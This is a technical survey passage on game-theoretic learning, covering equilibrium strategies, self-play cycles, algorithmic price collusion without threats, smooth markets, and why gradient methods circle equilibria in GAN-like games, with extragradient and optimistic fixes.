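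An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it can win less than a strategy that exploits a particular opponent's weaknesses. Against someone who always chooses rock, the equilibrium mix wins nothing on average, while always choosing paper would win a point per round. But a player who always chooses paper can lose 2 points per round if the opponent changes to scissors. Brown and Sandholm add that methods for learning an opponent's weaknesses need too many rounds to compete with human ability, except in small games. In larger games an equilibrium strategy can still win, because opponents make moves that lose against it.

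### Strategies that beat one another in a circle

Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The simplest method is to train each new version to beat the last one. In the game with unequal stakes, a version that always chooses rock would lead to one that always chooses paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, but training has made no progress. Exploitability, which depends on how much each strategy loses to its best reply, is a better guide:

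| Strategy | Best reply | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Always paper | Scissors | 2 |
| Always scissors | Rock | 2 |
| One third each | Rock | 1/3 |
| 40/40/20 | Any | 0 |

By this measure, switching from rock to paper makes the agent worse, even though paper beats rock. The equilibrium gives training a fixed target that no later version of the agent can beat.

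In games such as chess, where both players see everything, some deterministic strategy is always optimal. When players hide information or move at the same time, they often have to randomise. Brown and Sandholm show how this can mislead a program that plans ahead. Suppose player 1 chooses first in rock-paper-scissors but keeps the choice hidden. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes player 2 will reply with the equilibrium mix values all three moves at 0. It may then choose rock every time, and player 2 can win by always choosing paper.

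### When interests are partly shared

The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum. In a general-sum game, player 2 might be able to hurt player 1 by leaving the equilibrium, even if player 2 gains nothing by doing so. The equilibrium may also be bad for everyone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If both give, each gains 2, and if neither gives, each gains 0. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. Giving always lowers the giver's own score by 1, whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for neither to give. A player who never gives cannot lose points, but both players would do better if both gave.

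In other games, the difficulty is having several equilibria. Suppose two players each choose A or B:

- If both choose A, each gets 10.
- If both choose B, each gets 5.
- If they differ, the player who chose A gets 0 and the player who chose B gets 9.

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, but if one designer's agent follows the first and another's follows the second, the agent that chose A gets nothing. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium players will reach "equilibrium selection". Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they both choose A, but A is the better choice for a player only if the other chooses it with probability above 5/6. Two learning agents that start with even odds between A and B would each get an average of 5 from A and 7 from B, so they would settle on B. People can sometimes coordinate on an answer that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling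 called a focal point, but agents trained separately may not share one.

### Three or more players

In a three-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy may not protect the player who uses it from losing. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, use the example of a majority vote in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise, the two in the majority gain half a point each and the third player loses one point. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. A player who chooses 0 while the other two choose 1 is therefore playing an equilibrium strategy, but loses a point every round.

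Randomising protects a player only partially. If the player chooses 0 with probability q, they lose q points on average when the other two both choose 1, and 1 − q when the other two both choose 0. Choosing q = ½ minimises the worst-case average loss, but that loss is still half a point, even though the game treats all three players alike and an equal share would be 0.

The minimax theorem also fails here when the other two players act as a team. If the single player commits to a strategy first, the team can hold that player to −½. If the teammates commit first, and each randomises separately, the single player can always get at least 0. The chance that both teammates choose 0 is the product of their separate probabilities, which breaks the convexity that the theorem requires. If they could share a coin flip, they would act as one player and the gap would close. *Teamwork makes von Neumann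 work* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) describes such gaps in team games generally, so these games need not have a single value.

Ge and colleagues tested whether self-play could find a good strategy in the majority game against opponents who never adapt. Both opponents chose 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51, so always choosing 1 wins about 0.01 points per round and always choosing 0 loses about as much. The tests covered three kinds of self-play based on well-known game systems. The first started from scratch, the second from a copy of the opponents' strategy, and the third from the same copy with a penalty for moving away from it. Between 42 and 52 per cent of runs settled on the losing choice, depending on the method and the size of the penalty.

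Ge and colleagues also ran a no-regret algorithm, whose average result over many rounds approaches or beats that of the best single action in hindsight. Trained directly against the opponents, it made the right choice every time. In a second game, with 30 players, self-play always settled on an equilibrium strategy that lost about 12.7 points per round against the chosen opponents, while the no-regret algorithm won 1 point per round.

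Ge and colleagues designed these tests to expose the weaknesses of self-play, so the results show only that it can fail. The no-regret algorithm's strategy was no safer against hostile opponents, who could still take a full point per round from it in the majority game. They also prove that an agent can't always secure an equal share unless its opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly. They argue that large gaming sites come close to meeting these conditions. When a site draws opponents at random from a large pool, facing them is almost the same as facing copies of the pool's average strategy. At a six-player table with a pool of 10,000, the difference in expected payoff is at most 0.0032, on a scale from −1 to 1.

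Brown and Sandholm give another example in which several players choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium wherever on the ring it starts, so players who each work out an equilibrium separately are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI points out that a player can therefore lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong human players consistently instead of reaching equilibrium, and Pluribus did so.

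### The Shoham critique

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, had already objected to research that treated equilibrium as the goal of learning. Many results in the field showed that a learning rule converges to an equilibrium of the one-round game when every player uses it. Shoham and colleagues called this "not well motivated" in itself and asked researchers to say which problem they were trying to solve. They identified five:

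- computing an equilibrium or another property of a game
- describing how people or animals learn
- finding which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another
- designing controllers for a team with a shared payoff
- designing an agent that earns a high reward among other agents

Equilibrium has an obvious role in the first and third. It rarely matters for a team, because the designer decides what every member does. An agent acting among others needs a high payoff against the opponents it is likely to meet, so an equilibrium strategy is useful to it only if it earns that payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy does guarantee a minimum expected payoff against any opponent.

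One of their arguments uses this game, where each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns more from Down whatever the column player does. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, the column player learns to choose Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and they get 3 and 2. A move that looks worse in a single round can therefore earn more over time by changing what the other player learns to do. A no-regret algorithm doesn't account for this because it compares its actions against the moves the other player actually made, ignoring how that player would have responded to different behaviour. Shoham and colleagues say that, for the same reason, no-regret learning always defects in a repeated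 prisoner's dilemma.

Shoham and colleagues also point to rock-paper-scissors tournaments, whose winners never play the equilibrium. The 2005 winner in Toronto, who beat a field of 495, claimed to read his competitors' minds. This is weak evidence, since the matches were short and someone had to win. Shoham and colleagues acknowledge that the example is partly a joke, and they expect that two players would approach the equilibrium if they repeated the game long enough.

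One proposal is that a learning agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, get at least its maximin payoff against everyone else, and perform well against copies of itself. These requirements keep the security guarantee without making convergence to equilibrium a goal.

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the critique in 2007 along with several replies. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that only some of the five problems matter to economics. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, argued that game theory can usefully describe only part of the field. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, approached the question through evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread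 through a population.

### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

Pricing software shows why it matters which game an equilibrium belongs to. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has long tried to keep prices fair by banning secret agreements between sellers. Sellers increasingly use learning algorithms, which can raise prices without any agreement. Economists have usually explained such high prices by saying either that the algorithms learn to threaten each other, for example by cutting prices whenever a rival does, or that at least one seller is failing to maximise its own profit.

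*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that neither is necessary. In its main model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and always chooses the lower price. In a single round, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so equilibrium prices are close to zero. If prices go up in steps of 0.01, no equilibrium price is above 0.02.

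Now suppose the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the second draws a random price between 0 and 1 every round. The second seller ignores its rival's prices, so it cannot make threats. When the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = ½, so the algorithm learns to charge about ½ and earns ¼. The second seller sells whenever its price is below ½ and earns ⅛. The buyer pays ⅜ on average, far above the competitive price.

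The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability c/p, for some number c and every p from c up to 1. The first seller then earns c at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. The second seller makes the sale at nearly all its prices below 1 and earns c ln(1/c), which is highest when c = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figures numerically, with up to 200 possible prices.

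The theorem applies when the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second responds in any way that earns it at least as much as uniformly random pricing. Both sellers then earn a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue, however finely spaced the prices are. There is even an equilibrium when sellers choose algorithms instead of single prices. For this, the first seller must use a stricter "no-swap-regret" algorithm, one that could not have done better by replacing every use of one price with another. If the second seller responds with the best fixed distribution over prices, neither can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching algorithms.

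Prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, or if both use one of several common no-regret algorithms that rarely choose a price with a poor average record. The same algorithm can therefore lead to low or high prices depending on what the other seller does, so a regulator could not judge it safe by examining it alone. The buyer is not a player in this game, so an equilibrium can be bad for the buyer. The model assumes that demand never falls as prices rise and that each seller can see the other's price distribution. It shows how high prices can arise without threats, but not how often this happens in real markets.

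### Smooth markets

Since equilibria in general games offer so little, designers could restrict themselves to games where equilibrium is better behaved. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, propose a class of games in which every interaction is a zero-sum exchange between two players. Player i controls the parameters wᵢ and tries to increase its profit:

πᵢ(w) = fᵢ(wᵢ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(wᵢ, wⱼ), where gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ = 0

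The first term is a private objective that depends only on the player's own parameters. Whatever one player gains from each g term, the other loses. Many GANs fit this form. So do adversarial training, in which one network faces a separate adversary for each training example, and self-play among a population of agents that score wins and losses against each other.

The restriction prevents some runaway behaviour. Suppose two players each have the profit w₁w₂ − (ε/2)wᵢ², where ε is small and positive. The only equilibrium is at w₁ = w₂ = 0, but both players would earn more at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Gradient steps from there increase both parameters without limit. Reversing the sign of w₁w₂ in player 2's profit makes the game a smooth market, and the players then spiral in to the equilibrium.

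In smooth markets, as in two-player zero-sum games, the symmetric part S of the game Jacobian contains only each player's own curvature. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a critical point in a smooth market is therefore a strict local Nash equilibrium exactly when it attracts nearby players, which is not true in general games. If every player's profit is also strictly concave in its own parameters, the players converge to a Nash equilibrium whatever their relative learning rates.

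A smooth market can have an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another outcome. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses the size of a gift to the other. A gift of size a lowers the giver's profit by a²/2 and raises the other player's by 3a, so player 1's profit is 3a₂ − a₁²/2. This equals a private objective, 3a₁ − a₁²/2, plus a payment, 3a₂ − 3a₁, so the game is a smooth market with strictly concave profits. The convergence theorem therefore applies, and both gifts shrink to zero, where each player earns nothing, although each would earn 4.5 if both gave gifts of size 3.

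Without concave profits, a smooth market may have no equilibrium. Letcher built a two-player example with only one critical point, which both players would want to leave. The results for smooth markets also assume that players move continuously. Balduzzi and colleagues do not claim that training is easy with steps of ordinary size.

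## Why gradient steps circle the equilibrium

The convergence theorem for smooth markets does not cover the rotating game, in which player 1 chooses x to minimise xy and player 2 chooses y to minimise −xy, because each player's loss is linear in the number that player chooses. The game's only equilibrium is the origin, because whenever one number is not zero, the other player can lower its loss without limit. Simultaneous gradient descent never reaches the origin from any other starting point, however small the steps.

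### A circle in continuous time, a spiral in steps

Player 1's gradient is y and player 2's is −x. If the steps are infinitely short, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so

d/dt (x² + y²) = −2xy + 2xy = 0

The players stay at a constant distance from the origin and circle it once every 2π units of time. When both numbers are positive, player 1 lowers x and player 2 raises y. Once x is negative, player 2 begins to lower y, and once y is also negative, player 1 raises x again. Neither player stops when its own number reaches zero, because each player's gradient depends only on the other player's number.

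With steps of size η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The new squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). For η = 0.1 that is only about 1.005, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far out as they started. Smaller steps slow the growth without reversing it. Each row of this table covers the same 100 units of time, or about 16 turns, from a starting distance of 1:

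| Step size | Steps | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 145 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1.05 |

Shrinking the steps during training doesn't help either, because no step brings the players closer to the equilibrium. If step t has size 1/√t, the distance after T steps is √(T + 1), or about 32 after 1,000 steps. If it has size 1/t, the distance levels off at about 1.92.

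Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the spiral geometrically. The continuous path follows a circle, but a discrete step moves along the tangent and lands outside the circle. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, used this same game to warn that gradient descent may not converge. They wrote that it enters a stable orbit, which is true in continuous time but not for simultaneous steps of any fixed size.

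### Taking turns

Many GANs update one network and then the other, and the order matters. Suppose player 1 moves first and player 2 responds to the new x:

x′ = x − ηy, then y′ = y + ηx′

Bailey and colleagues show that these alternating steps preserve a slightly altered version of the squared distance from the origin, which for this game is x² + y² − ηxy. If η is below 2, the points with a given value of this expression form an ellipse, and the players stay on the ellipse that contains their starting point. If they start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the origin stays between about 0.98 and 1.03, so they no longer spiral outwards, but they don't converge either.

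Each half of an alternating step slides points parallel to one axis, which changes the shape of a region but not its area. A patch of starting points therefore cannot shrink to a single point. A simultaneous step multiplies the area of every patch by 1 + η².

### The eigenvalue condition

The same calculation works near any critical point of a differentiable game. If δ is a small displacement from the point and H is the game Jacobian there, one simultaneous step replaces δ by (I − ηH)δ, up to smaller terms. An eigenvalue a + ib of H contributes the factor 1 − η(a + ib), and the displacement in that direction shrinks only if this factor is less than 1 in size:

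(1 − ηa)² + η²b² < 1, which means η < 2a / (a² + b²)

A positive step size can satisfy this only if a is positive. So, for small enough η, simultaneous gradient descent converges geometrically from nearby starting points exactly when every eigenvalue of H has a positive real part. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, 2018) state the same condition with the opposite sign because they differentiate the direction of movement instead of the gradient.

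An eigenvalue's real part a comes from the symmetric part S of the Jacobian H, and its imaginary part b can be nonzero only if the antisymmetric part A is nonzero. If S is zero, as in the game xy, every eigenvalue is purely imaginary and gradient steps don't converge at any step size. If A is zero, b is also zero and the step-size limit becomes 2/a, the same as for a single loss. If all the eigenvalues of S are positive, all those of H have positive real parts. The eigenvalues of H can also have positive real parts when some of those of S are not positive, as in the spinning saddle of Berard and colleagues.

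To see the cost of rotation, give each player in the game xy a small penalty for moving away from zero. Player 1 now minimises xy + (a/2)x² and player 2 minimises −xy + (a/2)y². The Jacobian is

- top row: a and 1
- bottom row: −1 and a

Its eigenvalues are a + i and a − i, so the players converge if η is below 2a/(1 + a²). The fastest step size is half that limit, and it multiplies the distance by 1/√(1 + a²) per step:

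| Attraction a | Largest step size | Steps to cut the distance a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 1,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 138,000 |

Without rotation, a single step of size 1/a would reach the origin. Once rotation dominates, reducing the attraction tenfold makes convergence about a hundred times slower, so a point can satisfy the condition for convergence and still take too many steps to reach in practice.

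Mescheder and colleagues found pure rotation in what may be the smallest possible GAN. All the real data are at 0, the generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator's score for a number x is ψx. With the original GAN loss, the only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the eigenvalues are ±i/2. The discriminator's slope ψ pushes the generator towards the data and keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0. The push is strongest at that point, so the generator overshoots, and the discriminator has to reverse its slope to push it back.

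In this GAN, simultaneous steps spiral outwards for every learning rate. Alternating steps followed stable cycles in experiments, and taking several discriminator steps per generator step would not bring the eigenvalues into the range needed for geometric convergence. The non-saturating loss converges in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that GAN training converges locally when the real and generated data are both spread out smoothly enough to have densities. Mescheder and colleagues argue that images don't meet this condition, since they lie on or near a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. Then, even when the generator is exactly right, nothing flattens the discriminator's slope in directions that leave the surface. The two-parameter example proves that ordinary training can fail to converge, but it cannot show how often image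 networks fail for this reason. The large imaginary parts that Berard and colleagues measured in trained networks are consistent with this explanation.

### Games with finitely many actions

Mixed strategies add the constraint that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. A standard learning rule for them is multiplicative weights, in which each player keeps a weight for every action and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by e raised to η times the payoff that action would have earned.

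In matching pennies, let Even show heads with probability p and Odd with probability q. When η is very small, multiplicative weights keep the following product almost constant:

p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

The product is largest, at 1/16, at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are ½. Each smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around the equilibrium, and the product is zero when either player uses a pure strategy. With steps of ordinary size, the product falls whenever the players are away from equilibrium. For example, if p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and η = 0.1, then q falls to 0.49 and the product falls from 0.06 to about 0.05998. The players therefore drift outwards from loop to loop, towards the edge of the square of possible strategies.

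Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this happens in general for zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, one that gives every action a positive probability. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium, which is zero only at the equilibrium. Under multiplicative weights this divergence does not decrease, and the strategies move towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. The result still holds if the players use different or shrinking step sizes, or if one uses multiplicative weights and the other gradient steps. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends it to a randomised version of the rule, where the strategies also move away from equilibrium even though their averages over time approach it.

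In continuous time, the players again circle endlessly instead of spiraling. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader", in which each player chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes total payoff so far minus a penalty for extreme choices. One penalty gives multiplicative weights and another gives a form of gradient descent. They proved that every rule in the family is "Poincaré recurrent" in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning that from almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The path need not repeat exactly, and with three or more actions it can be irregular.

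To prove this, Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe each player by the differences between the total payoffs of that player's actions, which determine the player's mixed strategy. An action's payoff does not depend on the player's own probabilities, so a region of these payoff differences keeps its volume as it moves. They also find a quantity that stays constant along each path, like the product in matching pennies, and use it to show that the path stays bounded. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, for the motion of planets, that a flow with both properties must keep returning close to where it started.

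If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that always loses, for instance, the players would gradually stop using the losing move and keep cycling among the other three. Players converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is in pure strategies.

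### Sensitivity to the starting point

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves that under multiplicative weights, the volume of a small region of total payoffs grows exponentially as long as the strategies stay a fixed distance from the boundary. This applies to every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones where both players have a dominant action. Two runs that start almost identically therefore drift apart, which makes the path hard to predict from an approximate starting point. A tiny gap doubles in a time at most proportional to 1/η², where η is the step size. In the game xy with η = 0.1, doubling takes about 139 steps.

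Cheung and Piliouras call this "Lyapunov chaos", a weaker property than the name may suggest. The simple spiral in the game xy also separates nearby runs exponentially, although a short formula gives its position at any time. The theorem concerns the gap in total payoffs, and near the boundary even a large gap may make little difference to the probabilities. Still, the result rules out predicting the payoffs far ahead from rough measurements. It also gives another reason to expect extreme strategies. Total payoffs can change by only a limited amount per round, so the volume they occupy cannot grow exponentially forever, and some starting points in the region must eventually approach the boundary. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) strengthens this conclusion for almost all zero-sum games, although its main theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors.

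### Circling behind a neural network

A network's parameters affect the payoffs indirectly, by determining the network's behaviour. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, model this with "hidden bilinear games". Player 1 controls parameters θ and player 2 controls φ. Smooth functions f and g turn these into the probabilities f(θ) and g(φ), which the players use in an ordinary zero-sum game such as matching pennies.

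Suppose the hidden game has two actions per player and an equilibrium at probabilities p and q. In continuous time, gradient descent-ascent changes the probabilities as follows, where v is a constant set by the payoffs:

- f changes at the rate −v ‖∇f‖² (g − q)
- g changes at the rate v ‖∇g‖² (f − p)

If both gradients had length 1, the parameters would follow the same circle as before. In general, the gradients speed up or slow down each player at different points, which distorts the circle into another closed loop. Flokas and colleagues find a conserved quantity for these loops and prove that the parameters repeatedly return to their exact starting values. This result requires that each player could reach its equilibrium probability from its starting point by following its own gradient. From other starting points, the parameters can also get stuck at points that are not equilibria of the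 hidden game, a problem caused by non-convex losses.

With more actions, training is recurrent rather than exactly cyclic, provided the functions are well behaved. For the S-shaped sigmoid function, Flokas and colleagues also show that discrete steps never decrease the conserved quantity, so training cannot converge to the equilibrium unless it starts there. These games are much simpler than a GAN, but they show that non-convex parameters alone do not stop the circling.

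### Why averages still converge

The last iterate, meaning the strategies in use when training stops, can be far from equilibrium while the average iterate is close to it. Let f(x, y) be player 1's expected loss and player 2's expected gain, and let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average mixed strategies over many rounds. Suppose both players use no-regret algorithms and have average regrets r₁ and r₂, the amounts by which their best fixed strategies in hindsight would have done better. If m is the average of f over the rounds actually played, then

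m ≤ min over x of f(x, ȳ) + r₁

m ≥ max over y of f(x̄, y) − r₂

Subtracting gives

max over y of f(x̄, y) − min over x of f(x, ȳ) ≤ r₁ + r₂

The left side is the exploitability of the average strategies. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues call this the duality gap in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026). As the regrets go to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

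Expected loss is linear in each player's mixed strategy, so a fixed strategy's average result against many opponents equals its result against their average. The game is also zero-sum, so the same number m appears in both inequalities and cancels. The argument holds even if the strategies never settle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that under their continuous rules, average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the fastest rate they consider possible, while the players' strategies circle forever.

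In matching pennies, the exploitability of the current strategies is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. It is at least about 1 near an edge of the square and about 2 near a corner, even if p and q both average close to ½ over time. Cheung and Piliouras compare this to two political parties whose average position is moderate because they swing between extremes, and a designer who deploys the final strategy gets one of those extremes.

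Averaging can also fail when the parameters are unbounded. In the game xy with simultaneous steps of 0.1 from (1, 0), the average position over the first 1,000 steps is about 1.44 away from the origin, farther than the starting point. The average gets closer if longer training runs use smaller steps. With 10,000 steps of 0.01, it is within 0.03 of the origin. With alternating steps, the parameters stay bounded, so their average converges at any fixed step size below 2. Extragradient and optimistic methods change the steps so that the last iterate converges.

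### Averaging weights is not averaging strategies

To use an average strategy, a designer must average the network's behaviour, because averaging its parameters gives a different strategy. Suppose a player shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and spends half its time at θ = 0 and half at θ = 4. It shows heads 50 per cent of the time at θ = 0 and 98 per cent at θ = 4, or 74 per cent overall. At the average parameter, θ = 2, it would show heads 88 per cent of the time. The convergence theorem of Flokas and colleagues for two-action hidden games therefore concerns the averages of f(θ) and g(φ), not the averages of the parameters θ and φ.

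The mismatch can be total in networks with hidden units. For example, a network can have two hidden units that each output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and subtracting the second output from the first gives x back. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but reverses the sign of the weight in each position. Averaging the two versions therefore sets every weight to zero, and the resulting network always outputs 0.

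A designer can average the behaviour by saving copies of the network during training and choosing one at random for each game or generated image. This requires storing many networks. The designer can instead train another network to imitate the mixture, but the imitation may be inexact.

Cheung and Piliouras note that averaging weights over training seems to work well in practice for many GANs, though it does not necessarily lead to convergence. Salimans and colleagues instead added a penalty to each player's loss for moving far from the average of its past parameters. With this penalty, gradient descent found the equilibria of some small non-convex games in which ordinary gradient descent kept circling. They offered the method as a heuristic and did not prove that it converges.

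### Shapley's game, where averages fail too

The oldest learning rule based on averages is fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. But *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, by Daskalakis and Pan, shows that with n actions, the error over t rounds may shrink only as fast as t^(−1/n) when ties between best replies are broken unfavourably. With ten actions, reducing the error tenfold could take ten billion times as many rounds.

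In general-sum games, the averages may not converge at all. Shapley proved this in 1964 with a game that has three actions per player. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 wants to match player 2's number, and player 2 wants to choose the number just below player 1's, counting 3 as below 1. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each number a third of the time. Suppose both players begin with 1. Player 2 eventually switches to 3, player 1 follows, and player 2 moves on to 2. They continue this way through six pairs of choices before returning to the start.

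Each run of identical choices must be long enough to outweigh the history before it, so the runs get longer. In the long term, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the previous one, and each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the cycle before. Because recent runs make up a fixed share of the history, the averages never settle. They approach a six-sided loop that does not pass through the equilibrium. At one corner of the loop, player 1 has chosen its three actions about 13, 59 and 28 per cent of the time.

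The example does not depend on exact payoffs. Shapley proved that play also fails to converge in a class of similar games, under any tie-breaking rule and when players take turns. He suggested that a counterexample must combine coordination with competition. It also needs more than two actions per player, since Koichi Miyasawa had already proved convergence for two players with two actions each.

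The players in Shapley's game switch so rarely that their average regret goes to zero. The argument for zero-sum games fails here because the players' average payoffs don't cancel. Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated. The correlation benefits both players here because they never use the three cells where both get nothing, so one of them earns a point every round. In the long run, each player's average payoff moves between about 0.41 and 0.59, while the Nash equilibrium would give each only a third of a point.

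## Update rules that remove the circling, and how far they work

Simultaneous gradient descent spirals outwards in the rotating game because each player responds to where the other was before the step. Suppose that both could instead use the gradient at the point where they are about to arrive. With player 1 minimising xy and player 2 minimising −xy, the step would be

x′ = x − ηy′ and y′ = y + ηx′

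Solving for the old position gives x = x′ + ηy′ and y = y′ − ηx′, so the old squared distance from the origin is 1 + η² times the new one. The players now spiral inwards at any step size. This update is the proximal point method, which dates from the 1970s. The new position appears on both sides of its equations, so training a neural network this way would require solving a system of equations in all the parameters at every step.

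Extragradient and optimistic gradient need less computation than the proximal point method and work because they approximate it, as Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019) showed in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*.

### Extragradient and optimistic steps

Extragradient, which Korpelevich published in 1976, estimates the destination with a trial step. From the current parameters θ, the players compute θ̃ = θ − ηξ(θ), where ξ is the simultaneous gradient. They then go back to θ and take the real step using the gradient at the trial point:

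θ′ = θ − ηξ(θ̃)

In the game xy, the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the real step leads to

x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

The extra terms −η²x and −η²y pull both players towards the origin. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − η²)² + η², which is 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901, and about 0.7 per cent of the starting distance is left after 1,000 steps. The distance shrinks for any η between 0 and 1. It shrinks fastest at η ≈ 0.71, where it falls roughly a thousandfold in 48 steps.

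The gain is just as large when rotation is the dominant force but not the only one. With an attraction of a = 0.01 added to the rotating game, plain gradient steps need about 138,000 steps to reduce the distance to the equilibrium a thousandfold. Extragradient with η = 0.7 needs about 44, though each step requires two gradient calculations.

The optimistic gradient method avoids the second calculation by reusing the previous gradient:

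θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2ηξ(θₜ) + ηξ(θₜ₋₁)

The optimistic gradient method assumes that the gradient will change during the next step by as much as it changed during the last one. In the game xy with η = 0.1, it leaves about 0.6 per cent of the initial distance to the equilibrium after 1,000 steps, using half as many gradient calculations as extragradient. It converges in this game only if the step size is below about 0.58.

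In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues applied this rule to GANs. In their simplest test, the generator only shifted its noise by a vector θ, the discriminator's score was linear, and the data were centred at (3, 4). This is the rotating game in more dimensions. Gradient descent cycled around the right answer, and momentum, a gradient penalty or extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle without removing it. Optimistic steps converged, even with gradients from random samples, as long as the samples were reasonably large. On CIFAR-10, an optimistic version of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, also achieved better Inception scores than ordinary Adam.

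### Rules that use second derivatives

For small steps, the gradient at extragradient's trial point is approximately ξ − ηHξ, where H is the game Jacobian. In a purely rotational game, −H equals Hᵀ, so the correction term −ηHξ equals ηHᵀξ. Other rules add a term like this directly, with a strength the designer chooses.

*The Numerics of GANs* (2017) introduced consensus optimization, in which every player also reduces ½‖ξ‖², half the squared length of the simultaneous gradient. Its gradient is Hᵀξ, so the players follow ξ + γHᵀξ for some positive γ. In the game xy, ½‖ξ‖² is ½(x² + y²), and the extra term pulls the players towards the origin with strength γ. On image networks, alternating gradient steps made the losses fluctuate wildly, while consensus optimization kept them almost constant. Its final results were slightly better on one architecture, and the advantage grew when the networks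 had another layer.

This rule can converge to bad critical points, because ½‖ξ‖² is lowest at every critical point. For example, a single player with the loss −x² has a critical point at 0, which is a maximum. Gradient descent correctly moves away from it, but the consensus rule replaces the gradient −2x with −2x + 4γx, which leads the player to the maximum whenever γ is above ½.

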